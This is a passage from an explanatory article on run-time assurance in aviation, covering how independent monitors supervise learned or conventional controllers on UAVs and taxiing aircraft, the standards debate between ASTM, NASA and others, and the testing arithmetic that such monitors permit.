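In flight tests at NASA Langley, one monitor compared a multirotor's position with a map of obstacles twice a second and reacted to any obstacle within 50 feet (15.2 metres). We can estimate how fast a UAV could safely fly with that threshold by assuming a position error of 3 metres and braking at 3 metres per second squared. The UAV may cross the threshold just after a check, so the worst-case delay is 0.5 seconds plus an assumed 0.3 seconds for the decision, the switch and the start of braking.

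| | Steady 5 m/s | Steady 8 m/s | 5 m/s, speeding up until braking starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position error | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| Distance during the delay | 4 m | 6.4 m | 5 m |
| Braking distance | 4.2 m | 10.7 m | 9.1 m |
| Distance needed | 11.2 m | 20.1 m | 17.1 m |

On these assumptions, 50 feet is enough for steady flight at up to about 6.5 metres per second. The last column matters more for a learned component, because an untrusted network may accelerate towards the obstacle until control is taken from it. Allowing for acceleration of 3 metres per second squared reduces the safe speed to about 4.4 metres per second.

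A fixed-wing UAV can't stop in midair, so its recovery has to end in a maneuver it can sustain, such as circling clear of the boundary. Engineers can work out in advance which states are safe, or have the computer simulate the recovery during flight, as Auto GCAS does. Simulation handles changing situations better, but the further ahead it extends, the more an error in the wind estimate or the aircraft model affects the result.

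### A badly trained network on a taxiway

Collins Aerospace tested the method on a network that steers an aircraft on the ground. The work was part of Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, Collins worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, and built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform.

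The network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centre line from camera images. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's distance from that line without using the network:

| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Adds up the measured velocity over time | By preference |
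| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with a conventional edge and pattern detector | When satellite navigation is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up the measured acceleration over time | When neither of the others is available |

A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. The system then commands normal speed, slow or halt, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would stop. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the network time to improve its estimate. Slowing down also avoids some unnecessary stops. An aircraft standing on a runway is a hazard, and the team had made avoiding such stops a safety requirement. The team generated the selector and the speed logic from formal specifications, with a proof that each was correct.

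To produce unsafe behaviour, the engineers deliberately trained two networks badly. They trained one only on morning images and tested its steering at four in the afternoon, first without the monitors and then with them. They trained the other only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe with both networks.

These runs show that the arrangement can contain a network with a serious defect. They don't show how reliably it does so, because the slides don't give the number of runs, missed interventions or unnecessary stops, or specify whether the runs were simulated. The engineers had also chosen a defect whose effect, drifting away from the line, was what their monitors measured.

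The three monitors are not fully independent. A velocity error of 0.1 metres per second would add up to a position error of 6 metres in a minute, so the system uses the vision monitor to reset the satellite-based position. The inertial monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. If the vision software followed the wrong painted line, its error could spread to the other two monitors.

The system uses a network, even though conventional software can find the line, because the network's task is harder than the monitor's. The network has to steer smoothly down the middle, while the monitor only has to detect that the aircraft is heading for the edge. Cofer himself asks whether engineers can always define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They could on a taxiway, which has painted lines and a surveyed position.

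*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration of collision avoidance. A network and a conventional planner each proposed a path around another aircraft, and an assured monitor predicted where each path would lead before selecting one. The tests included a moving weather cell and a deliberately defective network. The other aircraft broadcast its position by radio, so the monitor didn't have to find it in a camera image. However, the monitor would have had no warning of an aircraft that didn't broadcast.

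Collins engineers used a verifier to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network and found that it failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor might have contained that error in flight, but the developers could correct it only because they had examined the network itself.

### Several hazards at once

The 50-foot obstacle monitor was one of several on an eight-rotor UAV. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes 115 flights. The monitoring computers worked independently of a commercial autopilot and also tracked the battery, the pilot's radio link, satellite navigation and the danger to people below if the UAV fell. Safeguard provided the geofence. In the first 61 flights, the computers only recorded the commands they would have given. In the next 54, up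 to October 2023, they could send those commands to the autopilot.

With several monitors, the software needs a rule for choosing between conflicting responses. Here an immediate landing had priority over flying to an assigned landing place, which had priority over hovering. On one flight the UAV was between two virtual buildings and above a dense virtual crowd. The response to the buildings was to hover and the response to the crowd was to land immediately, so the UAV began to descend.

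The software did what its designers intended, and a controlled landing is less dangerous than a fall. But landing there with real people underneath could have caused the injuries the rule was meant to prevent. It may have been better to move away from the crowd first.

On another flight, the autopilot's own protection acted first. A brief drop in a radio signal triggered its built-in return to a landing place just as the UAV was nearing a virtual building. Two protective functions on one aircraft can therefore issue conflicting commands. In 2024 NASA began studying how to coordinate such functions, including a system that detects and avoids other aircraft.

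Ancel and colleagues report no significant errors or delays and say the autopilot obeyed almost immediately in nearly all cases. But every response was an ordinary mode of the unassured autopilot. They acknowledge that a full version needs a separate, highly assured controller in case the autopilot can no longer control the aircraft. The tests also provide little evidence about learned components, because the supervised function was a conventional autopilot.

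Other researchers have put learned controllers in that position. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used UAVs as stand-ins for spacecraft, controlled by networks that had learned by trial and error. The first issue of ED-324 excludes such networks, but a monitor can supervise them because its limits don't depend on how they were trained.

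### What a monitor needs in order to be trusted

NASA published guidance on this question to inform the FAA and the writers of standards. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, recommend that developers give a monitor at least as much assurance as the function it watches, and enough for the worst outcome it is supposed to prevent. Their other recommendations include these:

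- The monitor and recovery function are simpler than the function they supervise.
- Whatever makes that function fail doesn't disable them too.
- The monitor confirms that its inputs are valid.
- The recovery is safe from any state in which the monitor might call for it.
- Switching back and forth doesn't make the aircraft unstable.

Watchkeeper's stall protection shows why the third point matters, since it checked a false airspeed against a correct limit and did nothing.

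ASTM and NASA differ on how much work remains for the developer of the network. ASTM offers its architecture for functions that can't pass conventional assurance. Brat and Pai of NASA say that adding a monitor doesn't remove the duty to assure the function it supervises, because the two may interact in unforeseen ways. They point out that ASTM also tells designers not to use a monitor to make up for a poor complex function. Designers can't know whether the function is poor without assessing it, and Brat and Pai argue that assurance objectives provide the basis for that assessment.

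According to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023), where the monitor, switch and recovery function need level A, current practice would still require at least level C for the network. The designers could claim this reduction in level only once in the whole aircraft. The monitor would have to detect every dangerous failure of the network in all operating conditions, and no network failure could be allowed to disable the monitor.

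Engineers can probably meet the last condition by keeping the monitor and the network separate, but Fenn and colleagues doubt that engineers can meet the other two. A manufacturer therefore can't expect an assured monitor to make a completely unassured network acceptable for the most critical functions, at least under current practice.

### Hazards that only the network can see

Airspeed and position are good quantities to monitor because a probe or a satellite receiver measures them without the network. Suppose instead that a UAV uses a camera and a network to check that nobody is standing where it is about to land, and the network misses a child in a grey coat. If the UAV descends at the right speed, inside its geofence, with a full battery, no monitor of those quantities would intervene. To catch the mistake, a monitor would have to detect the child, which is the task that engineers couldn't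 specify.

One alternative is to monitor the network's input and treat its output as unreliable whenever the image looks unlike the training data. Fenn and colleagues point out that many such monitors are themselves learned, so they need the same assurance that the network lacks. The network can also give a wrong answer on an image that resembles the training data.

Relying on the network's own uncertainty estimate has a similar weakness, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output. Fenn and colleagues discuss a design that accepts more uncertainty when the situation is less dangerous. But assessing the danger generally requires perception, which must itself already be assured. The Collins team used a monitor that compared images with the training data, but only to help decide when the aircraft could resume after slowing or halting. The other monitors continued to check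 the aircraft's position.

Supporters of run-time assurance can reply that engineers should look for a different quantity to monitor. An aircraft that reads runway signs could also carry a map of the lines where aircraft must stop before a runway. A monitor could then use the aircraft's position to enforce those lines, without reading the signs. Similarly, a range sensor can measure the distance to an obstacle without identifying it.

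This is a good reply wherever such a quantity exists. It turns part of a perception problem into a geofence or a distance limit, which engineers know how to assure. But a map doesn't show a runway that closed an hour ago, and a range sensor may not distinguish a crouching child from a bush. The operator could fence off the landing site, but then the UAV could no longer land wherever it was needed.

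### Fallbacks and frequent interventions

A monitor also needs something safe to switch to. A multirotor can hover or land over an empty field, but if its battery is failing over a crowd, every option may be bad. If only the network can find a landing place, the recovery function has to work without a landing place. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) starts with this kind of question for a network that flies in formation, using a hazard analysis to identify the constraints before defining the collision and geofence protection, because a monitor can enforce only the limits that someone has identified.

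Even a good recovery carries some risk, so a network that triggers recoveries too often is dangerous however reliable its monitor is. Suppose the recovery fails once in 1,000 uses and the network triggers it once in ten flight hours. The UAV would be lost about once in 10,000 hours, ten times as often as EASA allows for all technical causes at SAIL IV. To stay within that limit, the network could trigger a recovery no more than once in 100 hours.

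By the same arithmetic, the monitor greatly reduces the testing needed, which is the best argument for the method. Showing directly that a network loses control less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a loss, by the 3/T rule. With the monitor, 300 hours without an intervention would support a rate below one intervention per 100 hours, and about 3,000 successful trials would support a recovery failure rate below one in 1,000. A small company could do this much testing. The calculation assumes that the recovery works as well where the network fails as it does in the trials, but strong gusts, for example, could make both fail.

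The monitor may also intervene repeatedly in quick succession if the network steers the UAV back toward a boundary each time it regains control. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and note that it can wear out actuators and interrupt equipment. The designer can make the recovery function keep control until a release condition is met, such as the UAV reaching a set distance from the boundary. The monitor can instead adjust the network's commands gradually, as the bank limiter does, though more general versions of this need more computing power.

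Setting the threshold further out to be safe causes more false alarms. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. One pilot had warned that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, test flights showed how late pilots themselves would begin a recovery, and the designers aimed for the system to act no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

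A UAV has no pilot on board who would be annoyed by false alarms, so its designers could accept more of them. Brat and Pai allow for this where the danger is greater. But a needless recovery can still make the UAV land in an unplanned location or turn across another aircraft's path.

Hobbs and colleagues argue that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when the network changes, and that verifying it doesn't take more work as the network becomes more complex. This is true of the monitor and any proof about it. But a retrained network may trigger the recovery more often than the old one did, so the developer has to measure that rate again, which takes another 300 hours in this example.
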